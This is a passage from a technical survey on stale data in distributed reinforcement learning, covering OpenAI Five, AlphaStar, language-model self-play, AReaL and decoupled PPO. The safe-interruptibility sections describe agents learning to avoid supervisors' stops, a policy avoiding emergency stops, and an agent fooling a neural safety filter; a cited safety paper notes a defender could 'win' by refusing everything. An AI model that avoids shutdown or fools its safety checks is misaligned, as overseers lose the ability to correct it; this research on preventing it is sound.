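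Neither method uses importance ratios, so neither needs to assume, as earlier theory often did, that the variance of the ratios stays bounded. Both are guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which may not be a good policy. The guarantees assume that the policy changes smoothly with its weights and that every rollout has the same length. Language models give answers of different lengths, so stopping after the first M answers would favour short ones and bias the average gradient, even if every gradient in it was fresh.

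## OpenAI Five and the measured cost of stale data

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players each defend a base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the agent acts 7.5 times a second, so a game contains about 20,000 steps. Experience from such long games can be hours old before a learner uses it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) measured how much stale data harms training by adding delay on purpose.

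### How the training system worked

Rollout workers ran the game on CPUs at about half its normal speed. They sent each observation to a pool of GPUs, which ran the policy, a neural network with about 159 million weights, and returned an action. A second pool of GPUs, the optimisers, computed the updates.

Each rollout worker sent data to an experience buffer every 256 steps, without waiting for the game to end. Those steps covered 34 seconds of play and took about a minute at half speed. Each optimiser drew random samples from its own buffer. The optimisers had to wait for each other because they averaged their gradients before every update, but the rollout workers did not wait for them. After every 32 updates, the optimisers published a new version of the weights, and the GPUs running the policy picked it up about once a minute. A single game therefore contained moves by dozens of versions.

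In an earlier design, workers played a whole game with one set of weights before sending any data. By then, the optimisers could have made thousands of updates, and Berner and colleagues found that the gradients from such old data were "often useless or destructive".

### Staleness

Berner and colleagues measured staleness in versions of the weights rather than individual updates. If the optimisers are working on version M, data from version N has a staleness of M − N. A staleness of 8 means a lag of about 256 updates, far more than the limit of eight updates in the experiments on Qwen3-8B.

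To see what staleness costs, Berner and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed only in how long their data waited in a queue on its way to the optimisers. Each run covered about the first week of training, with batches an eighth the size of those in Rerun, a full-scale agent that OpenAI trained later. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on games against a fixed pool of opponents. A random agent rates 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. They then compared how fast the agents reached a given rating T:

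speedup(T) = versions the baseline needed to reach T / versions the delayed run needed to reach T

If the baseline needs 3,000 versions to reach a rating of 125 and the delayed run needs 6,000, the speedup is 0.5, so the delayed run learns half as fast.

Adding about eight versions of staleness slowed OpenAI Five's training significantly. This delay was only a few minutes in a project that lasted months, and Berner and colleagues had expected the huge batches and small learning rate to make it harmless. They plotted the slowdown for each queue length without listing figures, but they describe it as potentially severe beyond a few versions.

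The target staleness for the final system was between 0 and 1, and at that level asynchronous training seems to have done little harm. Berner and colleagues compared it with a synchronous run that used only current data and each sample at most once. The two runs learned about equally well per version, but the asynchronous run reached a rating of 150 nearly three times faster in wall-clock time.

The experiments don't show why older data did so much damage. One possible reason is PPO's clipping, which OpenAI Five used with a limit of 0.2 and which behaves oddly when the importance ratios are already far from 1 at the start of an update. Berner and colleagues suggested trying algorithms that handle off-policy data better.

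### Sample reuse

Because the optimisers drew samples at random from a buffer, they could use the same sample several times. The second measure, sample reuse, is the average number of uses:

sample reuse = samples the optimisers consume per second / samples the rollout workers produce per second

Berner and colleagues varied how often each sample was reused by changing the number of rollout workers. Using data two or three times on average could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the usual workers, each sample should have been used about eight times, although the measured figure was 6.3. The agent trained this way seems to have levelled off below a rating of 75, and Berner and colleagues concluded that reuse at this level may prevent an agent from ever becoming competent. But fewer workers also play fewer games at once, so some of the damage may have come from less varied data.

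Doubling the number of workers, so that the system produced about twice as much data as it used, gave the best results after about 5,000 versions. The extra data reduces repetition, because a sample reuse of 1 is only an average and some samples are used more often. If every sample spends the same time in the buffer and the draws are random, about 37% of samples are never used and 26% are used more than once. Repeats then make up about 37% of what the optimisers train on, compared with about 21% at a sample reuse of 0.5.

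For comparison, training reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times faster with eight times as much hardware and batches eight times as large. Halving the learning speed by reusing data would cancel most of that gain. Rollout workers are also relatively cheap because they run mainly on ordinary processors.

The results may not carry over to other algorithms or tasks. IMPACT, for example, did well on simulated robots while reusing data much more heavily, but it had a target network. The Dota 2 experiments also had only one run for most settings. Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 rating points, so chance could explain small effects but is unlikely to explain the largest ones.

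The experiments also don't cover late training. The highest rating in the comparisons was 175, while OpenAI Five eventually passed 250. Rerun's learning rate fell tenfold as the agent improved, which should make successive versions more alike and a lag of eight versions less harmful. But strong play may depend on finer distinctions that are harder to learn from stale data. A lower learning rate might also have helped the delayed runs, but Berner and colleagues kept it fixed.

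### When the opponent is also learning

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improved as it did. Experience from an old game therefore came from outdated versions of both the agent and its opponent, and importance ratios could correct only for the change in the agent's policy.

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. Suppose that in some game, attacking early beats building up resources, building up resources beats defending, and defending beats attacking early. An agent that learns only to beat its latest version may move from building up to attacking, then to defending, and back to building up. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first. An agent can also forget how to beat a strategy because its recent opponents no longer use it.

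The training reward does not show progress or forgetting. Berner and colleagues subtracted the opposing team's reward from the agent's own, so an agent playing an identical copy of itself averages zero however good it is. Detecting either change requires games against fixed opponents, which Berner and colleagues used to calculate TrueSkill ratings.

To prevent forgetting, OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Every ten versions, the system added a copy of the current agent to the pool of past opponents. Each opponent i had a score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. New opponents started with the highest score in the pool. When the current agent beat an opponent, that opponent's score changed to

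qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of opponents in the pool. A loss left the score unchanged. If all opponents are equally likely, N pᵢ is 1, so a win lowers the score by 0.01 and makes that opponent about 1% less likely to be chosen. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for how often the system picks each opponent. If the agent beats opponent i with probability w, the average fall per game is pᵢ × w × 0.01/(N pᵢ) = 0.01w/N, which depends on how easily the agent wins and not on how often the two play. Opponents that the agent beats easily fade from training, while difficult ones remain, however old they are.

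Berner and colleagues did not report a run without past opponents, so the Dota 2 results do not show how much this helped.

### Changing the game during training

The game also changed during the ten months of training. Its publisher released new versions, and OpenAI enlarged the network and added items, actions and observations. Restarting training after each change would have taken too long, so Berner and colleagues developed methods they called surgery to carry the agent's skill over to the new setting. They used surgery successfully more than twenty times.

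The simplest kind of surgery adds an input without at first changing the network's output. If a unit computes 2a + 3b, the new version computes 2a + 3b + 0c, where c is the new input. Training can then raise the weight on c if c proves useful. Zero weights did not work for doubling the network's memory, because the new units would all have stayed identical, so those weights started at small random values instead.

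When OpenAI added a new action, it started, where possible, with the action enabled in none of the games and slowly raised the share to 100%. It gave the agent control of "buyback", which brings a dead hero back into play, all at once. The agent and its opponents, which were copies of it, used buyback badly at first. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. Past opponents needed surgery as well, because a copy that the change had damaged would have remained a weak opponent for the rest of training.

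After most surgeries, OpenAI set the learning rate to zero for several hours. This gave the optimiser's running averages time to adjust, and the mix of games time to settle, before the weights began to change again.

Surgery saved time but may have limited the final result. Rerun started from scratch with the final game and network, used about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The comparison does not isolate the effect of surgery, though, because Rerun benefited from settings OpenAI had worked out during the first run.

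In one case, the original order of changes helped. Divine Rapier is an item that drops when its owner dies, so the enemy can pick it up. The original agent received it only after OpenAI had made its heroes share rewards fully. When it was available from the start in Rerun, the agents began to use it and became weaker against the reference opponents. With the item banned, they kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that a valuable item changing hands made individual rewards too variable to predict.

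### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind tackled forgetting in AlphaStar, a system that played the strategy game StarCraft II, by training agents to find each other's weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes training twelve agents for 44 days and regularly saving frozen copies of them, which formed a league of almost 900 players by the end.

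Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, were meant to play well. Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and six league exploiters searched for strategies that beat the league as a whole. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. A main exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. It then returned to its starting weights to search for another weakness.

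Vinyals and colleagues report that main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players in the league. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that the current ones could no longer beat. If x is the agent's probability of beating a past player, the system usually chose that player with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵏ, where k controls how strongly it favours difficult opponents. With k = 1 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it would play them in 7%, 33% and 60% of games, and it would never play an opponent that it always beats.

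Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. Elo is a rating of playing strength, measured here against separate test agents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
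| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The 21-point Elo gap between the first and last rows corresponds to winning about 53% of games, so by that measure pure self-play did almost as well as the mixture. But the agent trained by pure self-play lost more than half its games to at least one of its own past versions. Playing all past versions equally prevented much of this forgetting, but the agent learned slowly because it spent many games on opponents it could already beat.

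Adding main exploiters further raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of the whole league's resistance to exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

AlphaStar also trained on stale data. Its actors fetched new weights every ten seconds, and the learner used each piece of experience twice. Vinyals and colleagues found that V-trace made policy training more stable but could be inefficient because many StarCraft actions have the same effect. If two equivalent clicks have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and later 0.4 and 0.6, the first click's ratio of new to old probability is 0.5. V-trace then halves the influence of later prediction errors, even though the agent's play has not really changed. Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept V-trace for the policy but trained the value estimates without correction, which raised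 the win rate against fixed opponents from 49% to 73%.

The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so those games did not test whether people could find a weakness and use it repeatedly. OpenAI came closer to testing this when it opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding games its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning a total of 42 games.

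A league also takes a long time to train. *TStarBot-X* (2020), an attempt to reproduce AlphaStar's methods, reports that a single exploiter training period needed more than ten days. Shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on.

### Self-play in language models

Self-play for language models often replaces the opponent with a source of problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes the general form, in which a challenger writes problems, a solver answers them, and both learn from the resulting rewards. The problems change as the solver improves. If the solver learns by GRPO, the challenger must keep writing problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

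The rules of Dota 2 and StarCraft determine who won, but a model that writes its own problems may not know the right answers. According to *Search Self-play* (2025), the model's own knowledge limits earlier methods that rely on self-written problems. In the paper's method, a challenger writes questions whose answers can be checked against material retrieved from outside the model.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses one model in both roles and measures how far it has moved from the original. AlphaStar had a similar safeguard, a penalty for moving away from a policy trained on human games. In smaller experiments by Vinyals and colleagues, adding that penalty raised the agent's Elo from 1,020 to 1,400.

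The choice of opponents can also affect whether the finished model behaves well. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker to write prompts that elicit harmful answers and a defender to resist them. If every prompt were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything, so the attacker also rewrites harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

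These designs apply the idea of a changing opponent to language models, but they do not show whether the models cycle or forget the way game agents do. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes the theory of self-play in language models as still limited. Researchers could adapt AlphaStar's test for forgetting by saving attackers from throughout training and reporting the defender's worst result against any of them.

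## Interrupting learners that adapt to one another

Learning agents can adapt to their human supervisors, much as agents in self-play adapt to one another. A supervisor may need to stop an agent before it does damage. If being stopped reduces the agent's reward, training can teach it to avoid being stopped. When several agents learn in parallel, one may also adapt to interruptions of another.

### Safe interruptibility

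*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The designers considered carrying boxes the more important job, but the shutdowns have in effect changed the task.

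Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an override of the agent's actions. While it lasts, the agent picks its actions with probability

θI · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI) · π(a | s)

where I is 1 if the operator has pressed the stop button and 0 otherwise, π_INT is an interruption policy, such as backing away from a cliff, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys the button. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns the same policy in the long run whether or not people interrupt it. More exactly, the policy it learns must become optimal for the task without interruptions, even as θ rises towards 1.

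Whether an agent meets this condition depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and SARSA both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move Q(s, a) towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the maximum over all actions a′

SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

An example from a proof by Orseau and Armstrong shows the difference. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a earns 1 and action b earns nothing. Each step of delay halves a reward's value (γ = 0.5), so always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing b in state 1 is worth 1.8. If an operator forces the agent to take b half the time in state 2, going there is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. SARSA's targets include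 the forced actions, so it learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning's targets use the best action in state 2, whatever the operator made the agent do, so its learned value for taking a in state 1 is still 2.

Q-learning's ability to learn from off-policy data is an advantage here, although such data causes much of the trouble in distributed training. Drawing a′ from the agent's own policy when calculating the target is a small change that makes SARSA safely interruptible. This version is still on-policy in the usual sense, and *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) uses a similar variant to argue that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy does not predict how an agent responds to overrides. The response depends on whether the override affects the target. The paper also points out that an agent that ignores overrides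 will not learn to avoid damage to its own motors, because such damage likewise makes the executed action differ from the chosen one.

The policy gradient methods behind A3C, PPO and GRPO are less well suited to interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) lists policy gradients alongside SARSA as not safely interruptible without modification. In principle, importance ratios could help if the actor recorded the probability of each action with the override included. For example, if the agent's policy picks action *a* 90% of the time and an operator forces action *b* in half of all cases, *a* occurs 45% of the time and gets a weight of 2. This correction fails if the operator always presses the button and the agent always obeys, because *a* then never occurs.

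Leike and colleagues also built a test in which a corridor leads to a goal worth 50 points. One cell of the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends, and the agent loses 1 point per step for up to 100 steps. A button on a longer route disables the freezing, so an agent that maximises reward will press it. The two deep learning agents they tried on their suite, A2C and Rainbow (a descendant of DQN), learned to collect the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden safety scores for this and similar problems. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee for Q-learning would not apply here either, because freezing an agent in place is not the kind of override they assume.

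### Two cars on a narrow road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for reaching their destination quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never intervenes, and his car learns to follow closely because this keeps both cars moving fast. Adam can still override his car, but he no longer dares to brake, even when there is snow on the road.

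Running Q-learning in both cars does not prevent this. Suppose that keeping a safe distance earns Bob's car 10 points if Adam leaves his car alone and 4 if he brakes, and that he brakes half the time. Following closely always earns 8. Keeping a safe distance would be better by 2 points without interruptions, but with them it earns an average of 7, so Bob's car learns to follow closely. The maximum in its Q-learning target ranges only over its own actions. The behaviour of Adam's car, including the braking, comes from the data as part of the environment. A guarantee about overrides of a learner's own actions doesn't help here, because nobody overrides Bob's car.

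El Mhamdi and colleagues note that a malicious Adam could also time his interruptions to teach Bob's car something dangerous.

### Dynamic safe interruptibility

The definition for a single agent compares the learned policy with the optimal one. With several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and they may never settle on anything. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of single updates. It holds if, however people choose to interrupt, two conditions are met:

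- The agents keep trying every action in every state, without end, while θ rises towards 1.
- P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ), where Qₜ stands for the value tables of all the agents.

The equation requires that, given the current tables, the state and the action, what an agent learns from a step does not depend on the probability of interruption. This does not guarantee that the final policies will be unaffected, because interruptions can still change which states the agents visit and therefore which table entries they update most often. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that if the agents could settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, interruptions may favour one of them.

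Joint-action learners satisfy the definition fairly easily because they keep a separate value for every combination of their own action and everyone else's. Bob's car would store 10 for "keep a distance while Adam's car drives on" and 4 for "keep a distance while Adam's car brakes". If Adam's car brakes more often, Bob's car updates the second value more often, but it stays at 4. The general proof uses the same reasoning. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the joint action, and interruptions affect only which joint action occurs. Given the current state and the joint action, the outcome therefore doesn't depend on θ.

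The proof requires enough exploration, agents that can see one another's actions, and a learning rule that does not itself depend on θ. Q-learning meets the last requirement, but standard SARSA does not, because its updates use the next action, which an interruption may have forced.

Bob's car can know the value of every combination of actions without knowing which combination to expect. If it predicts Adam's behaviour from past drives, the interruptions still influence its choice. El Mhamdi and colleagues say the definition would have to cover such predictions as well as the Q-values. Joint-action tables also grow quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state.

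### Independent learners and discarded experience

Independent learners avoid these huge tables by storing values only for their own actions, and they treat the other agents as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues show with a very simple game that this breaks the guarantee. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if their choices match. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1, each with probability θ. Suppose B currently prefers 1. It then plays 0 only if nobody interrupts it, it happens to explore, which has probability ε, and its random choice falls on 0. When A plays 0, its chance of earning the point is therefore

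(1 − θ) ε / 2

With ε = 0.2, the chance is 10% without interruptions and 5% if θ is 0.5. What A learns about its own action therefore depends on how often someone interrupts B, even though both agents use Q-learning.

The remedy is to tell every learner after each step whether any of them was interrupted, and to have them all discard the step if so. In the steps that remain, B plays 0 with probability ε/2, whatever θ is. In the two-car example, Bob's car would learn only from periods when Adam did not interrupt his own car, and it would correctly value a safe distance at 10.

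Discarding interrupted steps is safe only if the decision to interrupt does not depend on the step's outcome. Suppose a car sometimes skids on a bend, a supervisor grabs the wheel whenever it does, and the system marks those steps as interrupted. Discarding them removes every skid from the data, so the car learns that the bend is harmless. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted histories can bias learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that interruptions depend on the state before the step and not on its result. Human supervisors often react to results, so engineers would have to check the timing of the interruption signal.

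### How realistic the assumptions are

The agent has to keep exploring, but if it always obeyed the button, it might never see what lies beyond the point where people stop it. Both proofs therefore let the agent sometimes ignore the button. One schedule that works sets θ, the probability that the agent obeys, to 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores about 14% of button presses after 1,000 steps and still ignores 7% after a million. A smaller constant makes it more obedient but slows exploration. The guarantee applies to the policy the agent eventually learns, and securing it makes training riskier. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

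Discarding steps wastes more data as the number of learners grows. If each of 20 agents has a 10% chance of interruption at every step, only 12% of steps involve no interruption. Each learner also needs a reliable signal of whether any other was interrupted, which could be hard to arrange for cars from competing manufacturers.

The proofs also assume that every state and action has its own entry in a table. In a neural network, all the values share the same weights, so extra updates in one state can change the values of others. Interruptions could therefore distort the estimates even if they only alter which states the agents visit. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work and suggested replaying more of the experience gathered long after the last interruption. Nobody appears to have published a test of dynamic safe interruptibility with several deep learners since then.

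Recent experiments with single agents show a problem that such a test might have to handle. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned a policy while an expert could trigger an emergency stop. When the software recorded each stop as the end of the episode, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate fell sharply, even with the reward for interventions set to zero. Losing the reward it could have collected in the rest of the episode was enough of an incentive. The remedy was to record each stop as a truncation, meaning that the recording breaks off but the task does not count as over. A3C would then calculate returns starting from V of the last state, instead of from 0 as it does when an episode ends.

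Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained simulated drones with PPO and let a supervisor take over for short periods. They excluded the interrupted steps from the advantage term of the policy update, because the policy had not chosen the executed actions, but still used them to train the value estimate and the network's memory. The memory kept updating while the supervisor was flying, which made collisions more likely after the policy regained control. The best of three designs that gave the network information about the override reduced these collisions by 74% compared with a standard network.

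In this training, the overrides came at random times, so the policy could not avoid them. If its actions had influenced the timing, rewards earned during an override could still have affected the advantages of earlier actions, and the policy might have learned to avoid the supervisor.

### When replayed experience describes old teammates

Even without interruptions, independent learners keep changing one another's environment, so stored experience reflects policies their teammates no longer follow. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists some simple responses, such as switching off experience replay or keeping only recent experience. These lose much of the benefit of replay.

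In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the old data. They trained teams of three or five StarCraft soldiers to fight teams of the same size controlled by the game. Each soldier was an independent Q-learner that saw only the area around it.

One method reweights old experience with an importance ratio for the other agents' actions:

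weight = probability of the teammates' recorded actions now / their probability at the time

Suppose a teammate used to join an attack 10% of the time and now does so 80% of the time. A recorded step in which it joined gets a weight of 8, and one in which it held back gets about 0.22. Unlike the ratios in IMPALA, these weights correct for changes in the learner's environment. They can be calculated only because the same system trains all the soldiers and can record their probabilities. Foerster and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2. The correction is only approximate because no soldier sees the whole battle.

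The other method labels each piece of experience with a "fingerprint", the training iteration and exploration rate when it was collected. The value network receives both numbers as extra inputs. A full description of the teammates' policies would require all their network weights, but the stored data come only from policies the teammates actually had during training. Knowing roughly when the experience was collected is therefore enough to tell those policies apart. The network can then learn that the same position is worth little with the unskilled teammates of early training and more with the current ones.

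Plain replay did better than no replay in every test, so outdated experience still helped. With a network that saw only the current moment, fingerprints improved performance greatly, while reweighting helped only slightly. As the soldiers became less random, most old actions became very unlikely under the new policies, so only a few pieces of experience kept much weight. Combining the two methods did not improve performance further.

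When the network had a memory of earlier moments in the battle, neither method helped in the three-soldier fights, but fingerprints still helped with five. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the network could infer the age of the data from its teammates' behaviour, since many random moves indicate an early stage of training. They supported this by estimating the exploration rate from the network's memory.

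A fingerprint could perhaps record interruptions too. Bob's car would then keep the steps in which Adam braked but learn a separate value for them. This would waste less data than discarding them, but it lacks a proof.

### Robot arms trained in parallel

A robot can break things while it is still learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (Gu, Holly and colleagues, 2016) describes training real robot arms to reach for targets and open doors. The arms sent their experience to a shared replay buffer, and a single learner trained one policy for all of them. Unlike the two cars, the arms were not part of one another's environment.

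The learner used a form of Q-learning for continuous movements and made about 100 updates a second. Each arm acted 20 times a second and fetched new weights only at the start of an attempt. An attempt at the door lasted 15 seconds in simulation, so at 100 updates a second an arm's policy would be about 1,500 updates old by the end. Even so, two arms working in parallel could open the door in 20 out of 20 trials after two and a half hours, whereas a single arm needed well over four hours.

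On the reaching task, a single arm learned more slowly than two or four and ended up with a worse policy. Gu and colleagues attribute this to slow data collection, which leaves the learner training on too little new experience. Four arms did little better than two.

For safety, Gu and colleagues limited the speed and position of every joint and kept the tip of the arm inside an imaginary sphere. If a command would have taken the tip outside, the software redirected the movement along the surface of the sphere and slightly inwards. These limits were enough for movements through empty space, but tasks that involved contact with objects needed extra rules. Because the software checks each command just before the arm moves, the limits work equally well however old the policy is.

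Such a limit is also an override, and what the robot learns from it depends on which action the system records. If the system records the command, the limit becomes part of the environment, and the policy may learn to rely on it by pushing against the sphere. If the system records the corrected movement, Q-learning learns as if the limit were absent, as it does with an interruption. If the safety filter is itself a neural network, the agent may also learn to produce inputs that fool the filter into letting its actions through, as happened in an earlier experiment that Langlois and Everitt mention.

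## AReaL and PipelineRL, which update a language model while it writes

AReaL and PipelineRL, two open-source systems from 2025 that train language models, load new weights in the middle of an answer, whereas the robot arms kept their old weights until the end of an attempt.

### Why uneven answers leave hardware idle

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why synchronous training wastes hardware. One is that GPUs must wait for the longest answer in the batch. Its conference slides show a batch in which most questions take ten minutes and one takes two hours. A GPU that finishes after ten minutes sits idle for the remaining 110 minutes, or 92% of the time.

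The other reason is that GPUs generate text efficiently only when they work on many answers at once. A GPU has to read the network's weights from memory to produce the next token, and one reading can serve a hundred answers almost as easily as one. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured this in *PipelineRL* on a model with 7 billion weights and found that tokens per second rose almost in proportion to the number of answers, up to about 128 per GPU. A GPU with only a few long answers left therefore runs far below its capacity. Adding GPUs doesn't help much, because each one gets a smaller share of the batch.

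Some earlier systems let the learner train on one batch while the actors generate the next. Fu and colleagues point out that all the answers in a batch still come from the same version of the model, so the actors have to wait for the longest answer to finish.

### How AReaL works

AReaL uses three quarters of its GPUs for generation and one quarter for training. A controller sends questions to the actors. When an actor finishes an answer, it starts another question while a separate service scores the answer and stores it in a buffer. If the answer is code, for example, the service runs it against tests. The learner trains as soon as the buffer holds a full batch, and it uses each answer only once.

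When new weights are ready, the actors interrupt all their unfinished answers, load the weights and continue from where they stopped, so an answer may begin under version 5 of the weights and end under version 9. Without interruptions, an actor would have to finish its longest answer before loading new weights. In a test on four machines, interrupting raised generation speed by 12% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and by 17% for one with 7 billion.

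PPO assumes that a single behaviour policy μ produced the data. Fu and colleagues prove that an answer written by several versions of the model can meet this assumption. In a language model, the state includes all the text so far, so μ can be a policy that follows version 5 for the first 1,000 tokens, version 6 for the next 1,000, and so on. The only information about μ needed for the importance ratio is the probability that each token had when the actor chose it.

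### The admission rule

AReaL limits staleness by controlling when actors may start new answers. The controller accepts a request only if

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the number of answers requested since training began, including the new one, B is the number of answers in a training batch, i is the learner's current version and η is the maximum staleness. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose B is 100, η is 2 and the learner is at version 5. The controller accepts requests up to number 800, since 799/100 rounds down to 7, and refuses number 801 until the learner reaches version 6. If the learner uses answers in the order of their requests, versions 0 to 6 train on the first 700 and version 7 trains on numbers 701 to 800. An answer started at version 5 will therefore be at most two versions old when it is used. With η = 0, the controller allows exactly one batch per version, which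 is synchronous training.

However, answers do not always finish in order. The learner takes the oldest finished answers first, so it can pass over an exceptionally long answer that is still being written. In the example, the learner could reach version 5 by training on other answers while number 1 was still running, and the first tokens of number 1 would then be five versions old. The rule strictly limits the number of outstanding answers to (η + 1)B, or 300, but not their age. Li and colleagues make the same point about a similar threshold in their experiments.

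A small η brings back some of the waiting. With η = 0, the learner needs all 100 outstanding answers before it can update, so one slow answer delays the update. With η = 2, it needs any 100 out of 300. Fu and colleagues therefore recommend a large η, which requires a training algorithm that works with older data.

### Decoupled PPO

Ordinary PPO uses one old policy for two purposes, and Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, showed how to separate them. For one action, PPO maximises

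min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), with ρ = π/μ

Taking 1/μ out of both terms gives

(1/μ) min( πA, clip(π, (1 − ε)μ, (1 + ε)μ) A )

The μ in front corrects for where the data came from, so it has to be the policy that generated the data. The μ inside the clip function only limits how far an update can move the learner policy, and any recent policy can do that. Hilton and colleagues replaced it with a proximal policy, π_prox. Putting the expression back into the form of a ratio gives decoupled PPO:

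(π_prox/μ) min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), with r = π/π_prox

If π_prox equals μ, this is ordinary PPO. If ε is infinite, the clipping has no effect and π_prox cancels out, which leaves the importance-weighted objective ρA.

In the earlier example with two actions, left and right, ordinary PPO with ε = 0.2 learned nothing from the old data because both ratios were already past the clipping limit. In decoupled PPO, let π_prox be the learner policy at the start of the update, which chooses each action half the time. Both values of r then start at 1, so neither action is clipped, and the actions get their correct weights of 0.625 and 2.5. The update raises the probability of right, the better action, until clipping stops the increase at 0.6, which is 20% above the starting value of 0.5.

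Hilton and colleagues tested this on 16 video games by holding the data in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations before training on it. They compared three versions of PPO:

- Using a recent policy for both purposes made training highly unstable even with a short delay, because the importance ratios were wrong.
- Using the behaviour policy for both slowed learning at short delays, although the extra caution helped when the data was very old.
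- The decoupled version lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old.

With their settings, eight iterations contain 192 gradient updates, which is not far from the delay of about 256 updates that significantly slowed OpenAI Five, which used ordinary PPO. The games and networks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that clipping around an old policy caused part of the slowdown. Hilton and colleagues concluded that PPO only needs to keep the policy from changing too fast, and doesn't need to keep it close to the policy that collected the data.

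In their other experiments, the proximal policy was a moving average of the learner's recent weights. Fu and colleagues considered this too demanding for large language models, so AReaL uses the weights from just before each training step. When a batch arrives, the learner runs every answer through the network once to calculate π_prox before updating the weights. Hilton and colleagues estimate that a full training pass takes three times as much computation as running the network forwards, so calculating π_prox adds about a third to the learner's work.

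A-3PO, a later method that *SPO++* (2026) cites, aims to speed up this step. Its full title includes the phrase "staleness-aware proximal policy approximation", which means that it estimates π_prox in a way that accounts for the age of the data. In general, such an estimate could take little compute because the learner already has two probabilities for every token, the recorded one and its own. If these are 0.2 and 0.4, a recent policy probably gave the token a probability between them. The estimate would affect where clipping starts, but an error in it would do no harm where there is no clipping, because π_prox cancels out of the objective there.

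### AReaL's speed and the effect of staleness

Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with its own synchronous mode and with verl, another open-source system, which also ran synchronously. All the models had already learned to reason by training on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The scores are the percentages of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

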